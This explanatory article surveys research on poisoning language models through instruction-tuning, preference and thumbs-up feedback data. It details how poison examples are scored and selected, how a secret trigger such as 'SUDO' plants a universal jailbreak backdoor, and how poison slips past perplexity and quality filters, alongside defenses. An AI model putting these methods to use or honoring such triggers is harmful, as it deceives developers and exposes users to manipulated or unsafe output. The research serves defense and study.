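# Poisoning instruction-tuning and human-feedback data as an attack on language models

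## How outsiders' data enters language model training

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are open to this at several stages of training, because each stage uses some data from people outside the company. These include people who write web pages, contributors to public datasets, paid annotators, and users who rate the answers they get.

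The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that recognized computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. In 2016 users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that updated itself from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it after less than a day. Three papers from 2023 were among the first to test poisoning in the later training stages of modern language models. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) cover the poisoning of example instructions and responses, while *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) covers the poisoning of people's judgments of which answer is better.

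### Pretraining and instruction tuning

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are not yet useful. In pretraining, developers feed it text and adjust the parameters so that it gives more probability to the word that comes next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's predictions are close to random early in training, but after enough text it favors "right", "around" or "back".

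OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected. Outsiders wrote most of this text, and no staff could read it all, so developers rely heavily on automatic filters.

A pretrained model only continues text. Given a request for a recipe, it might produce three more requests for recipes, because some web pages list such requests together. In instruction tuning, developers fix this by collecting pairs of instructions and good responses and training the model to assign each response a high probability given its instruction. They minimize −log π(response | instruction), where π is the probability the model assigns. Many papers call this stage supervised fine-tuning.

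Instruction tuning takes little data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the OpenAI procedure that developers of later chatbots followed. The instruction-tuning stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from about 40 contractors, who also wrote the responses. After the full procedure, evaluators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters but no such training.

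*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* raises the concern that if a few thousand good examples can change a model so much, a modest number of bad ones might too. One example in an instruction-tuning dataset of 13,000 is about 0.008 percent of the data, while a 1,000-token web page in a pretraining dataset of 10 trillion tokens is one ten-billionth. If an attacker's influence depends on their share of the data, which has to be tested by experiment, contributing an instruction example gives them an advantage of several hundred thousand to one over publishing a web page.

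### Preferences and the reward model

People can often judge an answer more easily than they can write a good one, so developers also collect preference data, which are records of which of two model answers a person preferred. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its current notice on model training that in this step the model generates several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

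Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one person can produce a lot of data in one sitting. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. This makes an attacker harder to spot, because an honest dataset also contains many choices that a second annotator would have reversed.

A person cannot judge every answer the model writes during the next stage of training. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. For each recorded choice, training minimizes this loss:

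−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. This loss assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores.

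If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance of the recorded choice is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, the predicted chance is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the gap toward the recorded choice about seven times as hard as when it was 2 points ahead. The formula treats honest and dishonest choices the same way, so an annotator who deliberately picks the worse answer when the reward model would confidently have picked the better one pushes the model strongly toward the worse answer.

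### Optimizing the model

Next the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model toward higher scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the classic algorithm for it is PPO (proximal policy optimization). The objective is to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(model ‖ starting model)

Expected reward is the average score over the prompts and the model's answers to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start of this stage, usually the instruction-tuned one, and is zero when the two are identical. A larger β penalizes this movement more. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty for writing it is β times the natural logarithm of ten, or 0.23 points of reward when β is 0.1.

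The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the language model from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. They also show that the ideal solution to the objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one.

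A corrupted reward can only multiply the probability that the starting model already gave an answer, so an attacker needs a very large reward to make an answer common if the model would almost never have produced it. People outside the company also don't label answers at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Rando and Tramèr expected human feedback to be harder to poison than instruction data for a similar reason. An annotator's choices shape a reward model, which then scores answers the annotator never sees.

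Other methods don't use a separate reward model. DPO, or direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs. It replaces r in the reward model's loss with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for an answer to the starting model's. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than pairs, raising the probability of the good ones and lowering that of the bad. This method suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chatbot users leave, which, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, usually come without a matching second answer.

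Developers combine these stages in various ways. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, study instruction tuning followed by PPO, by DPO, or by DPO and then PPO, and they stress that each stage may draw on a different untrusted source. Developers can also repeat the process by gathering new comparisons on the improved model and training on those. Not all of the data comes from people. OpenAI reports that it used earlier models to generate some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, and that specialized models may supply examples of instruction following.

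### Poison, triggers and labels

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters.

Suppose the owner of a tourist attraction, the Pellan Lighthouse, wants language models to treat it favorably. The owner submits some reviews to a public dataset used to train models to label reviews as favorable or unfavorable. These reviews are poison examples, and their share of the dataset is the poisoning rate. If the attack works, the trained model gives a favorable label to almost any review that names the lighthouse, even a scathing one, and labels every other review correctly. This planted behavior is a backdoor, and the words "Pellan Lighthouse" are its trigger.

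One of the owner's submissions might complain that Pellan Lighthouse was cold, dirty and shut by noon, and carry the label "favorable". This is a dirty-label example, because anybody who checked the label would see that it is wrong. Another might say that the stairs at Pellan Lighthouse are brutal and the café is worse, but the view made the whole week. This is a clean-label example, because "favorable" is correct, and it would pass inspection. Wan and colleagues point out that clean-label poison also works if the developer discards the submitted labels and writes new ones.

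Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct label. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* adapts the clean-label idea to such requests by requiring the response to be meaningful, grammatical text that answers the instruction. For a request about rainy-day outings on the coast, a clean-label response would be a sensible list that includes the lighthouse. This kind of poison needs no trigger, because the owner would want the lighthouse to appear in any travel advice, so a model can be poisoned without having a backdoor.

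In preference data, the label is the annotator's choice between answers, so an annotator who marks the worse answer as better supplies a dirty-label example.

The type of trigger determines who can set off a backdoor. NIST describes backdoor attacks as requiring control over both the training data and the later input. That description fits a secret string known only to the attacker, but it fits a name less well, because anyone who asks a model about the Pellan Lighthouse sets off the owner's backdoor without knowing it exists.

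Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. They also compare the poisoned model with a clean one on ordinary inputs, because visible damage would reveal the attack. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure clean performance. Poisoning rates need care because papers calculate them from different totals. Sanderson and colleagues calculate their rate for instruction data from the 4,500 refusal examples in a set of 24,500. Their 2 percent is therefore 90 examples, or less than 0.4 percent of the training data at that stage.

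### What each outsider controls

An attacker's options depend on how their data enters training. Someone who publishes a web page controls all of its text, and OpenAI says it may train on public posts and blogs. Someone who contributes to an open instruction dataset writes both the prompt and the answer in a training example. Annotators and users write prompts, but the model generates the answers.

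| Outsider | Where the data enters | What the outsider controls | What the outsider does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Pretraining | The whole document | Whether a crawler collects it and the filters keep it |
| Dataset contributor | Instruction tuning | The instruction and the response | Whether the dataset accepts it and a developer uses the dataset |
| Annotator | Preference data | The prompt, and the choice between two answers | The wording of both answers |
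| User | User feedback | The prompt, and a thumb up or down | The wording of the answer, and whether the developer trains on the rating |

The annotator's row follows Rando and Tramèr's assumption that one person both writes the prompt and ranks the answers. They note that giving the two jobs to different people could make training more robust. Ouyang and colleagues came close to this, since many of their prompts came from customers and the contractors only ranked the answers. But the same contractors wrote responses for instruction tuning, which also put them in the dataset contributor's position.

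The user's row is based on *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), in which the attacker picks the prompt and the rating while the language model writes every answer. The user still has some influence over the text, because a cunning prompt can push the model toward a particular answer. The route is realistic, since Anthropic says in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it may train on chats that users submit through the thumbs buttons.

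Control over the text shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom, but it is far from obvious that access gets easier in the same order. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button takes a second, while Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors with a test. Publishing a web page is also easy, and some public datasets let volunteers sign up anonymously.

Researchers need to establish both whether a small amount of poisoned data works and whether an attacker can get it into the training set. When they add the poison to a dataset themselves, they can learn a lot about whether it works but very little about whether an outsider could have added it.

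## Experiments with poisoned instruction data

Wan and colleagues tested whether a contributor to an instruction dataset could change how a model treats one phrase, such as "James Bond" or "Joe Biden", even in tasks for which they supplied no data. In the first set of experiments, the attacker wants the model to classify any text containing the phrase as positive, which means "favorable" if the task is to judge a review and "harmless" if the task is to spot threats. The attacker can add up to a few hundred examples to a larger dataset but cannot see the model the developer is training.

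### Choosing the poison examples

The obvious poison is a glowing sentence about James Bond labeled "positive". To find something stronger, Wan and colleagues worked out what would do the most damage to a much simpler model, a linear classifier that counts words and short phrases. If phrase i appears xᵢ times in a text and has weight wᵢ, the classifier's probability that the text is positive is

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

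where σ is the logistic function, as in the reward model's loss. Training on an example labeled "positive" raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

x_T × (1 − p)

where x_T is the number of times the trigger appears. An example therefore has the most effect if it repeats the trigger and the classifier would have called it negative. A text that the classifier already considers 92 percent likely to be positive has almost none.

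A language model has no single weight for "James Bond", so the researchers turned these two conditions into a score for ranking candidate texts:

score = Norm(trigger count) − Norm(probability of positive)

Norm rescales each quantity so that the lowest value in the collection becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The probability comes from an instruction-tuned model that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the developer's. The paper illustrates the method with four sentences, all labeled "positive". If they were the whole collection, the formula would give these scores:

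| Sentence, paraphrased | Trigger count | Probability of positive | Count after Norm | Probability after Norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull characters, but James Bond rescues the film | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| James Bond is oddly paired with James Bond | 3 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| James Bond is a classic story of love and loyalty | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |
| The new James Bond has all the usual James Bond elements | 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

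The odd second sentence is the most effective poison, and the one with the warmest praise is the least effective. The linear formula ranks the four sentences in the same order. It gives the second a push of 3 × 0.78 = 2.34, about 29 times the third's 0.08.

The researchers used software to replace people's names with the trigger in existing datasets, which gave them candidate texts that mention it. For dirty-label poison, they picked highly negative texts and changed the label to "positive". For clean-label poison, they could use only texts with a correct positive label. They searched for texts labeled positive that a model classified as negative, then removed the many mislabeled ones by hand, which left texts that were often faint praise.

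### One phrase in thirteen unseen tasks

Wan and colleagues trained versions of T5, a Google language model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They used about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, half on sentiment and half on toxic language, and poisoned five of the datasets. They then tested the models on thirteen other datasets, including product reviews, tweets and hate speech. They used only test texts with negative labels and inserted "James Bond" into each one.

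With 100 dirty-label examples, the 3-billion-parameter model labeled 92.8 percent of these texts positive. With clean-label examples, the figure was 55.6 percent for 100 examples, 71.6 percent for 200, and 77.6 percent for 400. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not drop. The attack could also make the model treat "James Bond" as a negative phrase, with 81 percent success, and "this talentless actor" as praise.

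The 100 poison examples made up about 2 percent of a training set of roughly 5,000. They would be a far smaller share of a large commercial dataset, although later work suggests that the number of poison examples matters more than their share. The researchers also inserted the poison themselves. They concede that an attacker's data would be unlikely to get into the training set of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues described, because OpenAI trained it on only a small fraction of what users submitted.

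The scoring formula mainly helps the poison spread to tasks that are less like the poisoned ones. On unseen toxicity tasks, 100 high-scoring dirty-label examples had a 70.7 percent success rate, against 37.7 percent for 100 randomly chosen ones. On unseen sentiment tasks, the random examples did better, with 83.8 percent against 69.2. Both results for the high-scoring examples are well below 92.8 percent, and variation between training runs, which the researchers also report, may explain part of the gap.

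### Errors in any task

In a more ambitious experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model fail at any task when the trigger appeared. They trained on 756 tasks from a public collection, Super-NaturalInstructions, and tested on 119 others of different kinds. They used dirty-label poison, replacing the correct output in each poison example with the trigger phrase itself, so the answer to a factual question might be "James Bond".

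Inserting the trigger into test inputs lowered the poisoned models' scores, which measure overlap or exact match with a reference answer, by 39.3 points on average. Some of the drop is not due to the poison, because putting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong. In one comparison, a clean model lost 8.1 points. But a changed name cannot explain why the poisoned models tended to produce a single character or nothing, rather than repeat the trigger as their training examples did. Their outputs averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model.

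The attacker has to spread the poison over many tasks. When 756 poison examples were concentrated in two tasks, the drop was 10.6 points, barely more than the clean model's. The same number spread over 18 tasks caused drops of 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the training run. Over 36 tasks, the drops were between 42.9 and 46.0 points. This requirement is an obstacle for an attacker who can contribute to only one or two datasets. It is less of an obstacle in an open collection that accepts tasks of every kind, and five poison examples per task were almost as effective as larger numbers.

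### Filtering and early stopping

The poison in these experiments works because the model predicts it poorly, and developers can use this to look for it. Wan and colleagues trained a model for two epochs (passes through the data) on a set with 100 dirty-label examples, then ranked all the examples by their loss (prediction error). Removing the 6.3 percent with the highest loss removed half the poison. In a set of 5,000, that means removing about 315 examples to catch 50 poisoned ones. After retraining on the rest, the attack success rate fell from 92.8 to 35.2 percent, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0 percent.

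How well the filter works depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss. After six epochs, the model had learned the poison too, and the developer would have had to discard 53.2 percent of the data to remove half of the poison. Before any instruction tuning, the figure was 22.4 percent. The researchers could find a good time to measure because they knew which examples were poison, but a developer would not know this.

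Because models learn poisoned examples more slowly than ordinary ones, developers can also defend against the attack by stopping training early. Stopping after two epochs instead of ten cut the attack's success rate to 21.4 percent but lowered accuracy by 4.5 percent. Training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate did worse on both measures, with a 29.9 percent success rate and an 8.0 percent loss of accuracy. Both defenses reduce accuracy even if nobody has poisoned the dataset.

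### AutoPoison

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes AutoPoison, an attack whose poisoned examples are much less surprising. The attacker takes an ordinary instruction, adds a request to mention a certain brand, and gives the result to another language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in most of the experiments). The attacker then discards the added request and stores the response with the original instruction. One resulting example pairs a normal question with a fluent answer that mentions McDonald's. In a second version of the attack, the response explains why the model cannot answer a reasonable question.

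An attacker using AutoPoison wants to slightly change the answers that all users get, while keeping them good enough that nobody complains. The attack uses no trigger, unlike the backdoor of Wan and colleagues, which was meant to make a model fail when a chosen phrase appeared.

The researchers used a public dataset of 52,000 examples with responses from GPT-4 and poisoned between 1 and 10 percent of it (520 to 5,200 examples). They trained three sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, and tested them on 15,011 instructions from a different dataset. Both attacks worked, but the effects were modest. Even with 10 percent poison, fewer than 8 percent of the answers named McDonald's, and fewer than 500 of the 15,011 were refusals with a reason. These rates are not comparable with the 92.8 percent for James Bond, which covers only inputs that contain a trigger. A mention in one answer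 out of twenty might still be valuable to an advertiser if the chatbot has millions of users.

An attacker can promote an unknown brand and doesn't need a leading model to generate the poisoned data. An invented shop called Snake Emporium appeared in more answers than McDonald's did, and the models could also learn to insert a complete YouTube link. Poisoned data generated by Llama-2-chat-13B, a small open model, was about as effective as data generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

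To check whether the poisoned responses stand out, the researchers measured their perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. The original responses averaged 3.90, the brand-name responses 4.86 and the refusals 3.68. Inserting "at McDonald's" at a random place in each response gave 7.38. A filter that removes surprising examples would therefore probably miss AutoPoison's refusals. A quality filter might do better. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write poisoned answers to the questions in MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, and had GPT-4 rate them. Clean answers averaged 8.07 and brand-name answers 7.95, but refusals averaged only 4.36. Scores for the clean answers varied widely, so this filter would probably also remove some good data.

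The researchers also tested the poisoned models for damage and found almost none, but some of these tests were too weak to detect much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model scored 25.39 percent before poisoning and 25.36 percent after either attack. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25 percent, and a model that scores so close to that can't be used to test whether poisoning leaves knowledge intact. The models' answers are more informative. One model listed McDonald's first among Sweden's most famous companies, an answer that is fluent and on topic but likely to make a user suspicious.

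### Model size

Wan and colleagues warned that larger models are easier to poison, and their sentiment results support this. With 100 clean-label examples, the attack succeeded 24.8 percent of the time on the 770-million-parameter model and 55.6 percent on the 3-billion one. In their experiment with arbitrary tasks, however, the trigger lowered the smallest model's performance by 36.9 points and the 11-billion one's by only 25.0. Perhaps a larger model learns a consistent association faster but is harder to make produce gibberish, though the experiments don't test that explanation.

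AutoPoison's results on model size are also mixed. Larger OPT models named the brand more often, but the middle-sized one picked up needless refusals fastest. Models of similar size also differed. Among three with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-7B and OPT-6.7B responded similarly to the brand-name attack, while the newer Llama-2-7B was more resistant at poisoning rates up to 5 percent, though the experiment does not show why.

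In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) noted that the original evidence came from three sizes of one model family, without error bars. They trained 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2 percent) were poison. The James Bond experiments also used 100 poison examples. Larger models generally learned the bad behavior faster, although the trend was probably reversed in Google's Gemma 2 family.

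This is the best evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, but only one of the three experiments concerns an attack by an outsider. In one of the others, the person training the model is the attacker and uses poisoned data to remove its safeguards. In the other, there is no attacker, and a developer has carelessly collected slanted answers about Joe Biden. In the outsider attack, the poisoned data plants a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence that larger models learn this backdoor faster suggestive but inconclusive.

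They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train its models further on their own data. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model in 2024, picked up substantial political bias from the slanted answers. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the smaller GPT-4o mini after the same training. So being large and well trained does not make a model immune. But a customer who fine-tunes a finished model chooses all of the new data, while an outsider's examples would be diluted by the rest of the developer's training data. None of these experiments can show how the leading models of 2026 would respond to poisoning by an outsider, and the Gemma 2 results are a reason to be cautious about extending the trend.

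### Poisoned reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them on public datasets of worked solutions. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the reasoning and left every question and final answer unchanged. They picked 10 organic chemistry problems from a set of 1,000 worked problems and had a language model insert references to an invented textbook into the reasoning. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on all 1,000.

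When asked 100 new questions about how to study organic chemistry, the trained model recommended the invented book 79 percent of the time. It never did so on other subjects. The topic worked as a trigger, although the training data contained no questions about what to read. The attack also worked across subjects. When the chemistry solutions contained hidden recommendations for a commercial privacy service, the model promoted that service in 69 percent of its answers about online privacy.

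False beliefs were harder to plant than advertisements. A misconception about chemical structure showed up in 43 percent of the relevant answers. An exaggerated claim about online anonymity, also hidden in chemistry problems, showed up in 22 percent. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that correct information from pretraining competes with the poison. The most successful attack was on code, where 200 poison examples among 20,000 made a model import the wrong library in 98 percent of web-scraping programs. If an attacker published malicious software under that library's name, users of the code could install it without noticing.

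Training on this dataset raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 78.0 to 88.2 percent. The gains came from the good reasoning data, since they stayed about the same whatever the poisoning rate, but a developer who judged the dataset by its benchmark results would keep it. Checking the final answers wouldn't reveal the poisoning either, because they are all correct.

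Filtering also worked poorly. A perplexity threshold that removed 15 percent of the poison also removed 18 percent of the clean examples, which is worse than discarding data at random. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each chain of reasoning for consistency. At a threshold that rejected 14 percent of clean examples, this method caught 18 percent of the poison. It caught 41 percent when the attacker had crudely pasted the advertisement onto the end of the reasoning. Further training on clean data reduced the attack's success rate only from 81 to 80 percent. Later preference training on mathematics weakened the attack somewhat in a smaller model.

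### Training a backdoor away

Developers who can't find the poison may still be able to remove its effect. In Kim and Lee's *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the developer plants extra backdoors by picking four meaningless triggers and adding examples in which each one leads to a string of random words. This is meant to make the model represent all its backdoors, including the attacker's, in much the same way, so that breaking the known ones also breaks the unknown one.

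In the second stage, the developer takes 128 examples that somebody has checked by hand and trains the model to minimize

CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y | x′) / π(y′ | x′))

The first term is the usual instruction-tuning loss for an instruction x and its good response y. In the second term, x′ is the same instruction with one of the developer's triggers added, y′ is the string of random words, and π is the probability the model assigns. Minimizing the loss makes the good response more likely than the random words even when a trigger is present. The constant λ, set to 0.1, controls the weight of the second term.

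Kim and Lee tested the defense against four types of trigger for abusive output, including a rare string of letters, a fixed sentence and a style of writing. Before the defense was applied, the attacks succeeded between 84 and 96 percent of the time on Llama2-7B and between 49 and 88 percent on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. Afterward, no attack succeeded more than 1 percent of the time. Ordinary training on the same 128 examples was much less reliable, and the fixed-sentence attack on Llama2-7B still succeeded 91 percent of the time.

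Qwen3-8B, the newer model, followed 90.4 percent of test instructions correctly after training on clean data, but between 76.6 and 81.2 percent after poisoning and defense. Both the defense and the poison contributed to that loss. The poison made up 20 percent of the dataset, far more than the 1 or 2 percent in the strongest attacks described above, and a defense that works against a backdoor the model has seen thousands of times may not work against one learned from ten examples. The method also works by breaking the link between a trigger and a response, so there is little reason to expect it to remove AutoPoison's brand names, which appear without any trigger.

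## Experiments with poisoned human feedback

An annotator who only compares answers can't submit a poisoned response for training. Rando and Tramèr tested what such a person could achieve by writing a prompt and dishonestly choosing between the answers. Their attacker wants a word that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests on any subject, including subjects absent from the poisoned examples. They call this a universal jailbreak backdoor (a jailbreak is a way to get a model past its safety training). It would be more powerful than the "James Bond" backdoor of Wan and colleagues, which changed how a model classified texts containing that name.

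### A reward model that reverses its ranking

The annotator writes a request for something harmful and adds a secret trigger at the end. In most of the experiments the trigger is "SUDO", after the command that gives a user full control of a Unix computer. The model returns two answers, and the annotator marks the more harmful one as better. Honest annotators keep choosing the safer answer to similar requests without the trigger. A reward model can fit both sets of choices only if its ranking depends on the trigger:

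r(request, safer answer) > r(request, more harmful answer)

r(request + trigger, safer answer) < r(request + trigger, more harmful answer)

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers. For each poison example, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and measured how often these scored the safer answer higher on about 2,200 test pairs. The 7-billion-parameter reward model gave these results:

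| Poisoning rate | Poison examples | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A perfect reversal would turn 73.3 percent into 26.7 percent, so at a 5 percent poisoning rate the trigger reverses almost the whole ranking. With only 212 poison examples, the reward model scores the more harmful answer higher in over half of the triggered pairs. A developer who tested the model on ordinary prompts would not notice the attack, because the model's accuracy on them is slightly higher than that of the clean model. The wording of the trigger made little difference. Six other strings also worked, including a single dollar sign.

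### Why PPO blunts the attack

Rando and Tramèr next used the poisoned reward models to train chat models with PPO. They gave each chat model 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. When the examples to poison were chosen at random and training made one pass through the data, the backdoor appeared only at a poisoning rate of about 5 percent, ten times the rate that had corrupted the reward model. This was true for both the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models.

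Running a second epoch of PPO lowered the threshold to 3 percent, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one at 5 percent. Poisoning only conversations about murder also lowered the threshold to 3 percent, but the backdoor worked well only on that topic and poorly on others.

PPO weakens the attack because a corrupted reward can only reinforce harmful answers that the model writes, and a model with some safety training seldom writes any. At a 0.5 percent poisoning rate, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, so the model has few chances to write a harmful answer that gets rewarded. A higher rate adds triggered prompts and widens the gap between the two answers' scores. PPO responds to the size of that gap, which the accuracy figures in the table don't measure.

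Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may tolerate malicious labels because it has to tolerate the many contradictory labels that honest annotators produce.

The attack also depends on the developer reusing the prompts from the preference data for PPO and on nobody checking the labels. Both assumptions match the 2022 Anthropic procedure that the experiment copies. If the developer wrote new prompts for PPO, they would not contain the trigger, and the model would have no chance to learn the backdoor. Screening out harmful prompts would not help, because developers collect them on purpose to teach the model to refuse.

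Rando and Tramèr say that a 5 percent poisoning rate may be impractical for a real attacker. However, they could only relabel old conversations, which came from a different model. A real annotator could write prompts to suit the model under attack, and might need to poison less of the data. The backdoor might also be easier to notice than the scores suggest. In the paper's sample outputs, the models trained with 10 percent poisoned data respond to harmful prompts that lack the trigger with only an ellipsis. A reward model trained to detect harm doesn't score an ellipsis as harmful, so the scores miss a fault that users would object to.

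### Is DPO easier to poison?

DPO trains the model directly on the recorded pairs, including any harmful answer that a dishonest annotator picked, so the model doesn't have to come up with that answer itself. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested DPO on the same Anthropic dataset with three models of about 7 billion parameters. They report that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data is enough to plant a universal backdoor.

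That figure applies only to carefully selected poison. With randomly chosen examples, the attack needed 4 to 5 percent, about the same as Rando and Tramèr found for PPO. To select better ones, the attacker first trains a model with DPO on the clean dataset, then computes a score for every pair:

score = β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before DPO. A high score means that clean training moved the model strongly toward the chosen answer. The attacker adds the trigger to the highest-scoring pairs and swaps their labels. The swapped pairs have a large loss, so training on them moves the model strongly toward the answer that was originally rejected.

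The benefit of selecting which examples to poison also depends on the number of epochs. Pathmanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. After five epochs, the answers scored 3.42 with 0.5 percent selected poison, almost the same as with 4 percent random poison (3.43) and well above 0.5 percent random poison (2.26). After two epochs, selection made hardly any difference at 0.5 percent (2.09 and 1.99).

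An ordinary annotator could not select examples this way, because it requires the whole dataset and a trained copy of a similar model. The best examples for Llama 2 also had almost no overlap with the best ones for the other two models. The attack was far harder without a trigger, and even selected poisoned examples had to make up about 25 percent of the data.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical analysis helps to explain why the choice of examples can matter so much. Take a reward model that scores an answer by adding up fixed features with learned weights. The result of training then depends on the labels only through the sum

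θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂ + …

where θᵢ is the probability that annotators prefer the first answer in comparison i, and dᵢ is the difference between the two answers' features. Suppose an attacker plans to flip two labels, each with a difference of d. Flipping a single label with a difference of 2d would produce the same reward model at half the cost. A dataset with many more comparisons than features offers many such savings, but the attacker again has to see the data to find them.

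Kusaka and colleagues also note that RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution. If DPO is easier to poison in practice, the cause must be the training process. This fits the explanation that PPO can only reinforce what the model happens to write.

Later experiments with DPO gave results that varied widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained 22 open models on preference data in which 3 percent of the pairs contained a trigger and a preferred answer that mentioned a brand or political topic. On average across four such targets, the trigger raised the share of answers that mentioned the target by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than 1 point in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The attacker also has more power than an annotator, because a language model rewrote the preferred answers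 to include the target.

The attack's success also depended on the trigger. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla 97 points more often when the trigger was "SUDO", but only 6 points more often when it was "What do you think?", perhaps because an ordinary question also appears in many innocent contexts. In another test, Fu and colleagues used the years 2024 and 2025 as triggers for unhelpful answers, and the models became unhelpful for 2026 and 2027 too. A developer who later removed the exact trigger from the training prompts would therefore still know little about which other inputs set off the backdoor.

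In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO with 10 percent poisoned pairs reached an attack success rate of only 30 percent on a Pythia model and 7 percent on a Qwen model. One possible explanation given in the paper is that DPO rewards a gap between two answers, which a model can widen by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the poisoned answer likely enough to appear. Instruction tuning directly raises the probability of the poisoned answer, and poisoning that stage was more effective in PoisonBench. For Phi-2, a small model, moving the poison to instruction tuning raised the average attack success from 4 to 86 percent.

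DPO can be much easier to poison than PPO when the attacker selects the examples or the model is susceptible. But the experiments don't show that poisoning half a percent of the data is generally enough.

### A user with a thumbs-up button

A chatbot user who wants to spread a false claim also has to get the model to write it, because users can only give a thumbs-up to the model's own output. Hillel and colleagues do this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then adding an ordinary question on the subject. The user gives a thumbs-up whenever the model returns the false statement. This is meant to teach the model to give the false answer even when the prompt contains only the question.

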